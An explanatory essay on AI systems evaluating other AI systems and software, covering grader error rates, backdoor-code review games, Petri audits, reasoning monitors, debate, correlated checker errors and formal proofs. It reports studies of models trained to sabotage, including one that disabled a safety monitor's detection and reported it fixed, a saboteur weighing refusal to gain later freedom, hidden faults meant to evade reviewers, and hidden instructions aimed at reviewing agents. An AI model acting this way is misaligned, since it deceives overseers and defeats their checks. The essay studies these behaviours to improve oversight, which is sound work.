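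Estimating how often the network fails is much harder. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that developers should use a grader's measured errors to correct the reported failure rate, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds those errors into the estimate from the start. The basic correction, which epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests, is

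p = (q − f) / (s − f)

where

- p is the true failure rate;
- q is the share of outputs that the grader flags;
- f is the share of good outputs that it flags by mistake;
- s is its sensitivity, the share of real failures that it flags.

The legal grader flagged 37.9 per cent of answers, with f = 0.15 and s = 0.968. The formula gives 28 per cent, which matches the share of answers that people judged wrong.

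The same formula is unreliable for the runway network because q and f are almost equal. If the engineers believe that f is 1.00 per cent and it is really 1.01, the grader will raise 100 more alarms per million approaches than expected. If the grader's sensitivity is 90 per cent, these alarms will add about 112 failures that never happened to the estimate. People would have to check the grader's verdicts on roughly ten billion good approaches to measure f to within about one in a million.

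Engineers could avoid the formula by having people check every alarm and counting only confirmed failures. The failure-free test needed for 95 per cent confidence then lengthens from 3.0/p to 3.0/(sp), where s is the sensitivity. At a sensitivity of 90 per cent the test is only 11 per cent longer, and even at 50 per cent it is only twice as long.

That calculation assumes that the grader has the same chance of catching every failure. Suppose the grader, like the network, mistakes banks of ploughed snow for the edges of a runway. It will approve every picture in which the network makes that mistake, so those failures will be neither flagged to a person nor counted in the statistics. More tests won't reveal them, because s is zero for this kind of failure. The grader's average sensitivity won't reveal them either. If snow causes 5 per cent of the failures used to check the grader, and the grader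 catches all the others, its measured sensitivity will be 95 per cent, but it will be close to zero at an airport where snow causes nearly all the failures.

A second AI grader may not help much, because models tend to share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models repeated another grader's mistakes in 55.8 per cent of their verdicts, about twice the rate expected if their errors were independent.

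Natural failures are too rare to measure a grader's sensitivity well, so evaluators have to plant faults and count how many the grader catches. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers more often judge AI test oracles by their resemblance to a known oracle than by how many planted faults they catch.

### Reviewing code

An AI reviewer reads a program, with or without its specification, and reports what looks wrong. It has an advantage over an AI that grades pictures because it can point to a specific line, and an engineer can then run the program on an input that executes that line. This usually makes a reported bug easy to confirm, though a review that reports no bugs is harder to interpret.

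*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures how well one language model can detect a fault hidden by another, using a game called Backdoor Code. One model, the attacker, takes a correct Python solution to a competition problem and adds a hidden fault. The altered program must still pass the original tests but give a wrong answer on an input the attacker chooses. A second model, the reviewer, reads the program with its comments removed and decides whether it looks suspicious. The attacker wins only if the fault works and the reviewer lets it through.

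Even the strongest attackers won no more than about half their games against the weakest reviewers. Stronger attackers did better mainly because more of their faults worked, and their working faults were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker attackers. But the programs were short, while real flight software spreads related code over many files, and Engels and colleagues admit that many of the faults would be obvious to a person. A reviewer that flagged every program would never lose this game, so the win rate also doesn't measure how many clean programs a reviewer would flag.

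### Searching for failures

An AI evaluator can also choose the tests. *AutoODD* (Martin, Patrikar and Scherer, 2025) describes an agent that uses only black-box access to look for the conditions under which a learned component fails.

1. An engineer lists categories of conditions and the options in each, such as weather (none, heavy rain, snow, fog, thunderstorm).
2. A language model chooses one option from each category, guided by the results so far.
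3. The tool turns this description into an input, such as a picture, and runs the component on it.
4. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the result to update its estimate of how likely failure is under conditions that nobody has tested, and how uncertain that estimate is.
5. On a fixed share of steps, such as one in ten, the Gaussian process chooses the next test instead of the language model.
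6. At the end, the language model describes the pattern of failures in words.

This largely avoids the oracle problem, because the contents of a generated picture are known in advance. Martin and colleagues first tried it on a network that names the digit and the colour in a picture. There are 100 combinations, and they left ten out of the training data so that the network would fail on them. The agent did well when the missing combinations followed a pattern (every 7, or everything in cyan), because a few failures were enough to suggest the rest. It did much worse when the ten were chosen at random.

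Martin and colleagues then used the agent on AirTrack, a real system that detects other aircraft so that a pilot or autopilot can avoid them. The test scenes had 1,440 possible combinations of season, weather, cloud, background and time of day. The agent found failures faster when the Gaussian process guided some of its choices than when those choices were random. Nobody had planted these faults, so the share that the agent found is unknown. Martin and colleagues also give no false alarm rate. Some failures may have come from the artificial pictures, since an image generator made the scenes.

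The search is also limited to the engineer's list, which included "winter with snow" but not banks of ploughed snow. An agent that tried all 1,440 combinations might never produce a picture of a snowy field without such banks.

### Auditing language models

The test conditions for a language model are mostly conversations, which an agent can invent itself. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) is a free tool for this. A researcher gives an auditing model a short instruction, such as to pose as a hospital administrator and see whether the model under test switches off a monitoring system. The auditing model sets up the scenario, invents the necessary files and tools, and holds the conversation, going back to try another approach if one fails. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, and the researcher reads the transcripts with the worst scores.

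Anthropic ran 111 such instructions on 14 models, with five models taking turns as auditor and judge. It warns that the scores mean little in absolute terms because they depend on which scenarios the researcher chose. A low score therefore shows that a model did better than others on these scenarios, but it can't be used as a failure rate in a safety case. Anthropic also found slight signs that some judges favour models from their own company.

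In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI agent on models with planted behaviours and observed that it could not identify behaviour it never saw. One model gave glowing feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everybody else. Ordinary questions did not reveal this, but the difference became obvious when a tool that invented many kinds of user happened to include an Anthropic researcher.

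Anthropic's own researchers tested three earlier agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. An investigator agent had to find the hidden objective that three of four human teams had uncovered. A second agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers named, and a red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations looking for worrying behaviour. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a later blind trial that used a version of Petri on five models. The researchers had trained three of these models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it.

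| Evaluator | What researchers planted | What it found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator agent, one run | A hidden objective | Succeeded in 13% of runs | No rate given |
| Investigator agent, many runs pooled | The same objective | Succeeded 42% of the time | No rate given |
| Test-writing agent | Behaviours that researchers named | 88% of runs produced a test that distinguished altered models from unaltered ones | Counted in the other 12% |
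| Red-teaming agent | 10 behaviours | 7 | No rate given; a person reviews many suspect transcripts |
| Petri alone | 3 saboteurs among 5 models | 1 | No rate given |
| Petri and a human auditor | The same 3 saboteurs | 3 | 0 of 2 harmless models |

Treutlein and colleagues found that the agent alone missed two saboteurs because evidence of the sabotage was lost when it combined thousands of transcripts into a report and a set of average scores. The summaries of single transcripts nearly always described such behaviour correctly. In one transcript, a saboteur that had to repair a crashing safety monitor made the monitor's detection functions return nothing, then reported the problem fixed. But all five models, including the harmless ones, also misbehaved in many minor ways, which hid the sabotage in the combined results. If ten transcripts out of 2,000 score 10 and the rest average 2, the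 overall average rises only to 2.04. The human auditor found the saboteurs within two hours by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

For safety work, the worst transcripts matter more than the average. The trial was easy because the saboteurs did not try to hide their sabotage, and three saboteurs are too few to estimate a detection rate.

Audits have a further weakness if models can tell them from real work. Researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme had a judge compare audit transcripts with real ones and pick the one that looked more real. The judge picked the audit 4.6 per cent of the time, and 32.8 per cent after the researchers gave the auditor real system instructions, tools and code. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) also includes measures to make audits more realistic. But such comparisons also rely on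 an AI evaluator as the judge, and *Measuring eval awareness* reports that judges tend to rate whichever transcript comes second as more realistic.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. A monitor, usually another model, reads the task, the reasoning and the action, and scores how suspicious they are. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the action or alerts a person. The reasoning may reveal a harmful plan before it does any harm, and may show that an apparent mistake was deliberate.

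In Treutlein and colleagues' trial, one saboteur refused to release a model without permission. In its reasoning, it mentioned a hidden goal of sabotage and considered whether refusing would earn it more freedom later. An evaluator who saw only the refusal would have counted it as a pass.

A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can't detect a plan the model doesn't write down, or that the model has recognized a test without saying so. Reasoning without suspicious remarks is therefore weak evidence that the model has no such plan.

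False alarms matter more for a monitor than for an audit because a monitor runs all the time. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a detector that feeds the record of one model's work to a second model and looks for signs of falsification in the second model's activations. Its AUROC was 0.979, close to the perfect score of 1. With the threshold set to give false alarms on 2 per cent of harmless turns, it caught 56.8 per cent of the runs that contained falsification. At 1 per cent, it caught only 18.9 per cent. Even at the 2 per cent setting, a harmless job of 50 turns would have a 64 per cent chance of setting off at least one false alarm, if the alarms were independent.

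### Debate before a weaker judge

The methods described so far require an evaluator that understands the work well enough to judge it. Debate is meant to avoid this requirement. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model picks the winner.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018, based on a result in complexity theory. Suppose Alice claims that a program gives a certain result after a million steps, and a judge has time to check only one. Alice states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If her result is wrong, at least one half of the run contains an error, and Bob says which. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and they repeat the process. After 20 rounds a single step is left, and the judge checks it. If Bob can always find the faulty half, Alice can't defend a false result. In theory, a judge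 with limited time can use debate to settle any problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it runs (the class PSPACE). A judge who only checks a written proof is limited to the class NP, which computer scientists believe is much smaller.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to code review. Alice submits a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value. Alice traces through the function, and Bob disputes a call to a library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version, so the judge only has to look up the version number.

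The method fails if Bob knows there is an error but can't find it. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test lets Bob establish that the number isn't prime, but no known method finds its factors quickly. Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none contains a factor. Bob can't tell which range to examine, so he loses even though he is right. Researchers have also seen such arguments in experiments with people.

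Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the error.

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that it is right.
2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and splits her claim into smaller ones.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the smaller claims, which together imply a new probability for the original claim.
4. If the new figure differs from the old one in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, she loses.
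5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's new figure. Later rounds carry more weight, so Bob can't win by bluffing early on.

If Alice splits the false claim about the prime into ten ranges, Bob can give each a 10 per cent chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range she picks probably contains none, and Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that range into ten, he is off by about 1 percentage point. Alice can't show that he is badly wrong anywhere, so she gains almost nothing.

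They prove that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who can keep her from profiting on average from false answers, using not much more computation than she does. An honest Alice can also win, provided that she can answer all the smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts add up to only a small doubt about the whole. For example, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, the majority survives even if several turn out to be flawed.

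Safety arguments often lack this stability. The claim that a program has no dangerous fault is true only if every part is free of one. If a claim depends on ten parts, a 1 per cent doubt about each can become a 10 per cent doubt about the whole, so Bob can defeat a true claim by expressing mild doubt about every part. This is the safer kind of error, because it leads the protocol to reject good software rather than accept bad software. Alice would need overlapping evidence, such as several tests of each function, so that no single doubt could defeat the claim.

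The proof also has practical limits. The bound on Bob's effort includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor is 64 for two claims and about a billion for ten. The guarantee covers the average over some set of questions, so it depends on real questions resembling those in training. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of a mistake in the definition of stability, which three of the present authors found and corrected.

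Experiments with real models have given mixed results. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that debate helps when the judge is the weaker model. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found that it helped only human judges. Debate may therefore work better as an aid to a human reviewer than as a replacement for one. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) also points out that a debater can tell the truth and still disclose information that it should not.

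### When the evaluator is the weaker system

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how oversight worsens as the system being overseen becomes more capable than its overseer. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to predict results. A player rated 400 points below an opponent should win about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues rated language models on general ability, using public votes comparing the models' answers, and separately on four games in which one side oversees the other.

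They also considered oversight in stages, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of three stages has a 90 per cent chance of success, all three succeed only 73 per cent of the time. The table gives their estimates for the best number of stages when the gap in general ability is 400 points.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success |
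|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the side that is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate appears to perform much better than the other methods, but a judge would be right half the time by guessing. The estimates fall further as the overseen system gets stronger.

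These figures are rough because they come from straight lines fitted to the results, on the assumption that neither side's skill levels off. The attackers were ordinary models instructed to deceive, and a model trained to deceive might do better. The overseers in the code game also had less help than a real reviewer could have, who can run the program, compare it with a specification and demand a simpler version if it is hard to follow.

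The estimates have little bearing on the runway network, which isn't trying to outwit its evaluator. They matter more for AI-written code. A company will want its most capable model to write the software. It can then have the code reviewed by a weaker model with a longer track record, which may miss subtle faults, or by an equally capable model, which may be a copy of the one that wrote the code.

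## Do several AI checkers fail independently?

Two AI reviewers fail independently if a fault that gets past one is no more likely than any other fault to get past the second. If each misses one fault in 1,000 and they fail independently, the pair will miss only one in a million, and a third such reviewer would bring that down to one in a billion. But if the second reviewer is an exact copy of the first, it will miss the same faults, and the pair will still miss one in 1,000.

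### Why separate checkers miss the same faults

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in N-version programming. Several teams write the same program from one specification, all the versions run together, and a vote decides the output. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed why such versions would probably not fail independently, even if the teams never spoke to each other. They gave each input x a difficulty θ(x), the probability that a version picked at random from all those the teams might have written fails on x. Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

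P(one version fails) = E[θ]

P(two versions both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

On any single input x, the two versions fail independently, so if each fails with probability θ(x), both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, θ(x)² is larger than the square of the average θ(x) unless every input is equally difficult. Inputs nearly always differ in difficulty, and this alone makes the two versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent overall.

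The same reasoning applies to checkers. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs contain a subtle fault that each checker misses 10 per cent of the time, and the checkers miss nothing on the other inputs.

| Checkers that all miss | If misses were independent | With the hard 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Two | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Three | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁵ |

The rate at which two checkers both miss is 0.01 × 0.1², or 10⁻⁴, which is 100 times the rate if they failed independently. The second checker is still useful because it cuts misses to a tenth, but multiplying the two miss rates would have predicted a cut to a thousandth. Measuring each checker separately can't reveal the difference, because a single checker's miss rate is 10⁻³ in both columns.

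Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to versions that teams build by different methods. The chance that two versions fail together is then E[θ_A]E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B), where θ_A and θ_B are the chances that versions built by methods A and B fail on a given input. The covariance can be negative if the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. If an AI reviewer and a test program each failed on 1 per cent of inputs, and no input was in both groups, the pair would miss nothing. Two checkers of different kinds can therefore fail together less often than independent checkers would, which isn't possible for two of the same kind.

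### Programs written separately

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in a 1986 experiment. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar readings whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more random inputs. The versions were fairly good, with an average failure rate of 0.0007 per input, but several failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption at the 99 per cent confidence level.

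Supporters of N-version programming objected that the problem was too small to allow many different solutions, that the students had worked informally, and that 200 tests were too few to weed out bad versions. Knight and Leveson replied in 1990 that they had tested one assumption people were using to calculate reliability and had not claimed that multiple versions were useless. Their reply seems right. Butler and Finelli report that other researchers' experiments confirmed their result.

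More careful development might reduce joint failures, but it would also make them harder to study. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in a million executions, in a system that fails when at least two fail together. If the versions fail independently, the system fails about 3 times in 10¹² executions, which at one execution a second is a failure probability of about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without assuming independence, the hourly probability could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻². Because the system fails whenever two versions fail together, showing that it is extremely reliable means showing that joint failures are extremely rare, which takes the same impractically long test as before.

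A shorter test can be badly misleading. Suppose each of two versions fails once in 100,000 hours. If their failures were independent, they would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test has only about an 8 per cent chance of including a joint failure. The engineers would probably see none and conclude that the versions were independent, and their estimate of the joint failure rate would be too low by a factor of 1,000. An experiment can therefore disprove independence when failures are common, but it can't confirm independence when failures are as rare as aviation requires.

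AI has made such experiments easier to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 tests, and 27 of those ran a million inputs without a failure. But at least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

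Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The specification asks whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger if the points lie almost in a line. This mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs written by several companies' tools. Mistakes in geometry also caused many of the students' joint failures in 1986.

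Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote among every possible group of three programs. The average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs, and 68 per cent of the groups had no failures, compared with 56 per cent of single programs. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. But much of the improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which had caused more than half of the single-program failures. The groups that did fail averaged about 416 failures, so voting hardly helped once two of the three programs shared the geometry mistake.

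Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) ran a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, with twelve models, five programming languages and 224 programming-competition problems. They counted a program as reliable only if it passed every test for its problem. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24 per cent. Varying the language helped a little, and varying the prompt made almost no difference.

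Failures also overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum permitted size. The average overlap score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, but this exaggerates the difference because the score grows with the square root of the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. The scores correspond to ordinary correlations of roughly 0.68 and 0.77, which are both high on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical failures.

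Programs can also fail on different inputs for the same reason. In one problem, 34 faulty programs showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most contained the same error: they used only the dimensions of a grid and ignored how its values were arranged. A new set of inputs could make such programs fail together much more often than the first set did.

### Language models as judges

Writing a program is a different task from checking one, so these results don't directly measure how often two AI reviewers miss the same fault. Experiments with language models as judges provide more direct evidence.

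*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measures how much independent evidence a panel of AI judges provides. If k judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, so they were worth 2.18. Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help, because the formula never rises above 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 here. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Some of those items may have had a wrong answer in the key, but probably not enough to explain the difference.

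*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and no more than that even when they were unanimous. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. The 3.51 figure describes how much averaging reduces error in general. A safety engineer would care more about the 51 items that every judge got wrong, since no vote could have corrected them.

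In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues looked for the causes of shared errors in the multiple-choice answers of hundreds of models. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard this happened 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard from Hugging Face, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random.

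| Shared or individual feature | Effect on Helm, percentage points | Effect on Hugging Face, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +2.2 | +6.6 |
| Same base architecture | Not measured | +7.6 |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | about +5.5 | about +1.4 |

Buying the second reviewer from another company therefore helps only a little. It can also be hard to tell whether two products are really different. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related. Shared training data is another likely cause of shared errors, but none of these experiments isolates its effect.

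In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), similarity is the amount of agreement beyond what two models' accuracy would produce by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every answer, but this example leaves that out. Two graders that each get 90 per cent of pass-or-fail verdicts right would agree 82 per cent of the time if their errors were independent. If they actually agree 94 per cent of the time, κ is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67. They are then both wrong on the same 7 per cent of items, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

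Goel and colleagues found that AI judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's, but on multiple-choice versions of the questions the Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. An AI reviewer may also be lenient towards code from a model that resembles it, because it would miss mistakes that it would make itself. The experiment shows only a correlation, and it tested short factual answers, not code.

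Choosing the most capable models as checkers may make them more likely to fail together. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that mistakes were more similar among more capable models, even those from different developers. Kim and colleagues also found more agreement among accurate models. In programming, however, Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models.

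The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues looked at whether two models that were both wrong had picked the same wrong answer. A pass-or-fail reviewer can be wrong about a program in only one way, so the relevant question is whether two reviewers are wrong about the same programs. Nogueira and colleagues measured something closer to this. But Goel and colleagues' measure also counts how often errors coincide, so the difference in measures doesn't fully explain the disagreement. None of the three studies covers the newest models, and a company would have to measure how much its own reviewers' errors overlap.

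### Who checks the checker

An AI reviewer's approval counts as evidence only if somebody has shown that the reviewer is reliable. If the company uses a second AI to show this, it has to show that the second one is reliable too, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby accept several layers of protection, including guards for the guards. But the chain has to end with something people can justify on other grounds, and another model that misses the same faults doesn't give them those grounds.

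*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, and proposes requiring several agents, possibly with different models and prompts, to agree before a change is approved. It concedes that a model may miss the kind of vulnerability it tends to write, and recommends specialised security models for that. It also warns that an attacker can hide instructions in the code for the reviewing agent. This is especially serious for a panel, because one message can work on every member.

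*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues instead for checking code against a specification that a machine can apply the same way every time, such as a set of executable tests. Persuasion can't change the result of a fixed test that compares the aircraft's altitude with the selected one, and the test doesn't share a language model's biases. However, the tests need to come from a separate source. The paper cites research in which model-generated test suites mirrored the models' own errors. The specification can also cause shared errors. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguity in how programs should compare angles, and the original 200 tests did not catch the geometry mistake.

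Human review also brings some diversity. The same research found that AI verifiers' errors were tightly clustered, while people's were widely spread. But the students in 1986 and the models in 2026 both had trouble with geometry, so people and models may miss some of the same faults. A person who sees that three AI reviewers have approved a program may also read it less carefully, so it would be safer for them to review it before seeing the AI verdicts.

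The most direct way to measure shared blind spots is to plant faults and count how many get past every checker. Nogueira and colleagues checked their tests similarly, using a tool to make small changes to correct programs. The tests caught 86 per cent of the changes, and some of the missed changes didn't affect what the program did. If a company plants 30,000 faults and at least one of its two reviewers catches each one, it can say with 95 per cent confidence that both miss fewer than one in 10,000 faults of that kind. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take 3 million planted faults. In either case, the company can't plant a kind of fault that nobody has thought of.

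Such a test should cover the whole review process. In the experiment in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), 14 review sessions crashed, timed out or returned unreadable output, and the scoring at first treated them as reviews that had found nothing. The researchers excluded these sessions, but an automated pipeline with the same error would approve unreviewed code. A reviewer that can edit the code may also introduce faults. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) therefore counts fixes and new errors separately and judges the reviewer by the final program.

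### What a second checker adds

How much a second checker helps depends partly on how the company combines the verdicts. If either reviewer can block a program, a fault gets through only when both miss it, so the pair can't miss more faults than the better reviewer would alone. But the pair will also raise more false alarms. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good programs, together they could reject up to 2 per cent. A majority vote can miss more faults than its best member would alone, because two weak members can outvote a strong one. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, the most reliable pairing of two models scored 0.97 by voting, while one of those models scored 0.98 alone.

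Bloomfield and Rushby have little doubt that diversity makes systems more reliable overall, but say it is very difficult to work out by how much or to show that it helps in a particular case. They conclude that diversity probably improves safety significantly but adds much less to confidence in the assurance. If two reviewers each miss one fault in 1,000 and either can block a program, the company can safely claim that they jointly miss no more than one in 1,000. A large test on planted faults could support a claim of one in 10,000. The real rate may well be lower still, but the company can't claim one in a million just by multiplying the two reviewers' miss rates.

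## Can AI systems write proofs that a simple program can check?

A company that uses one AI to check another eventually needs a checker it can trust without relying on another AI's judgment. For ordinary source code, this can be a proof checker, a small, fixed program that reads a formal proof and checks that each step follows from earlier ones by the rules of logic. An AI system can then write both the code and the proof without anyone having to trust the AI. If the proof contains a mistake, the checker rejects it and the AI can try again.

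This works because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving it. Suppose a model writes a correct autopilot function only once in a thousand attempts. The model is useful only if the correct attempt can be identified, and if a program can do that, the model can generate attempts until one passes. The checker also doesn't share language models' blind spots, because it applies fixed rules rather than anything learned from data.

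### Verifying one function

Suppose an aircraft has five altimeters, and its altitude-hold program uses the middle reading so that it tolerates one or two faulty altimeters. To find the middle reading, the program must first sort the readings. An AI system could supply a verified sorting function as follows.

1. **Specification.** An engineer states in a formal language what the function must do. For any list of numbers, the output must be in ascending order and contain exactly the same numbers as the input, including repeats.
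2. **Code.** The AI writes the function. It might start with an empty list and insert the readings one at a time, each just before the first larger number.
3. **Proof.** The AI shows that inserting a number this way keeps a sorted list sorted, because everything before the new number is no larger and everything after it is larger. An empty list is sorted, so the list is still sorted after one insertion, after two, and so on for any length. Each insertion also adds one number and removes none, so the output contains the same numbers as the input.
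4. **Check.** The proof checker goes through a formal version of this argument and accepts or rejects it.
5. **Compilation.** A compiler translates the function into instructions for the flight computer's processor.

The proof covers every possible list of readings, while a test covers only the lists that somebody tried.

Verification tools differ in how much of the proof the AI has to write. In Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), the AI writes the steps, and a small program called the kernel checks them. In Dafny and Verus, the AI adds hints to the code, such as a condition that stays true each time a loop repeats, and an automatic solver works out the rest. This is less work for the AI, but engineers have to trust the solver, which is a much larger program than a kernel.

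### When the specification is wrong

If the engineer had specified only that the output must be sorted, a function that ignored the readings and returned an empty list would satisfy the specification, because an empty list has no numbers out of order. The proof would be trivial, and the checker would correctly accept it. Requiring the output to be as long as the input wouldn't fix this, since the function could return five zeros, and the altitude-hold program would then treat the aircraft as being at sea level.

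Real specifications have similar gaps. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues had language models write code and proofs for thousands of formal specifications, then inspected a sample of the successes by hand. In that sample, about 9 per cent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 per cent were poor translations from other languages. So roughly a quarter of the inspected proofs were valid but did not establish what someone originally wanted. The sample was small, with five solutions for each combination of language and data source.

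A machine can catch some of these errors. *Vero* (Ye, Lou et al., 2026) let AI agents submit a proof that no program could satisfy a specification, or that several specifications contradicted one another. These proofs exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method can't expose a specification that is too weak, because many programs satisfy it.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes how AI agents wrote and verified security software for secunet, a German company. In a program implementing SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof still succeeded because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The connection also appeared normal until the program tried to exchange an encrypted message with OpenSSH, a separately written SSH program, which revealed the error.

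### Code and tests from the same model

Models usually write both a program and its tests. Philipp warns that an agent can then make the same wrong assumption in both. In the case of the SSH error, for example, two copies of the agent's program would have swapped the fields in the same way, so a test that connected them would have passed.

Even tests from a separate source can miss many faults. In Ron and colleagues' missile-interceptor experiment, 44 per cent of the AI-written programs that passed the acceptance tests failed later. That figure comes from a single specification, so it isn't a general fault rate for AI-written code. Philipp gives no fault rate for the verified software, so a direct comparison isn't possible.

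Even with a proof, shared assumptions remain a danger if the same model also writes the specification. Philipp's agent wrote most of its own specifications, and a person reviewed them. The proof makes the reviewer's task smaller, because the checker establishes that the code meets the specification and the reviewer can concentrate on whether the specification is right.

Keeping some tests also helps. In FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers, the agent's code always packed two bits into each number. This is correct for the smallest version of the scheme but wrong for the larger ones. The proofs succeeded because they covered only run-time errors, such as reading beyond the end of a list. The official test data for the larger versions exposed the fault.

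### What AI systems have proved

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) attributes the rarity of verified software mainly to the work of writing proofs by hand. AI systems are quickly reducing that work. Bursuc and colleagues gave nine language models available in 2025 up to five attempts at most tasks. A typical solution was under 100 lines of code.

| Language | Tasks solved by the best single model | Tasks solved by at least one of nine models |
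|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.2% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The second column of results is fair to use here because a checker can identify the correct solution, whichever model wrote it. On tasks that gave the model an existing program and only required getting it through the Dafny verifier, the best single-model score rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent about a year later.

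Ye and colleagues set a harder test in 2026. It had 43 tasks, each a collection of related modules, with 2,705 specifications in total. An agent had 90 minutes to write the code and prove in Lean that it met every specification. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3 per cent of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 tasks. For safety-critical software, the number of completed tasks matters more, because a dangerous fault may be in the part that the agent couldn't prove. The two Claude models were often still writing proofs when time ran out, so a longer limit might have improved their results.

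In five cases, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler but less efficient one that met the same specifications. This substitution could be worthwhile in an autopilot if the specification includes a time limit.

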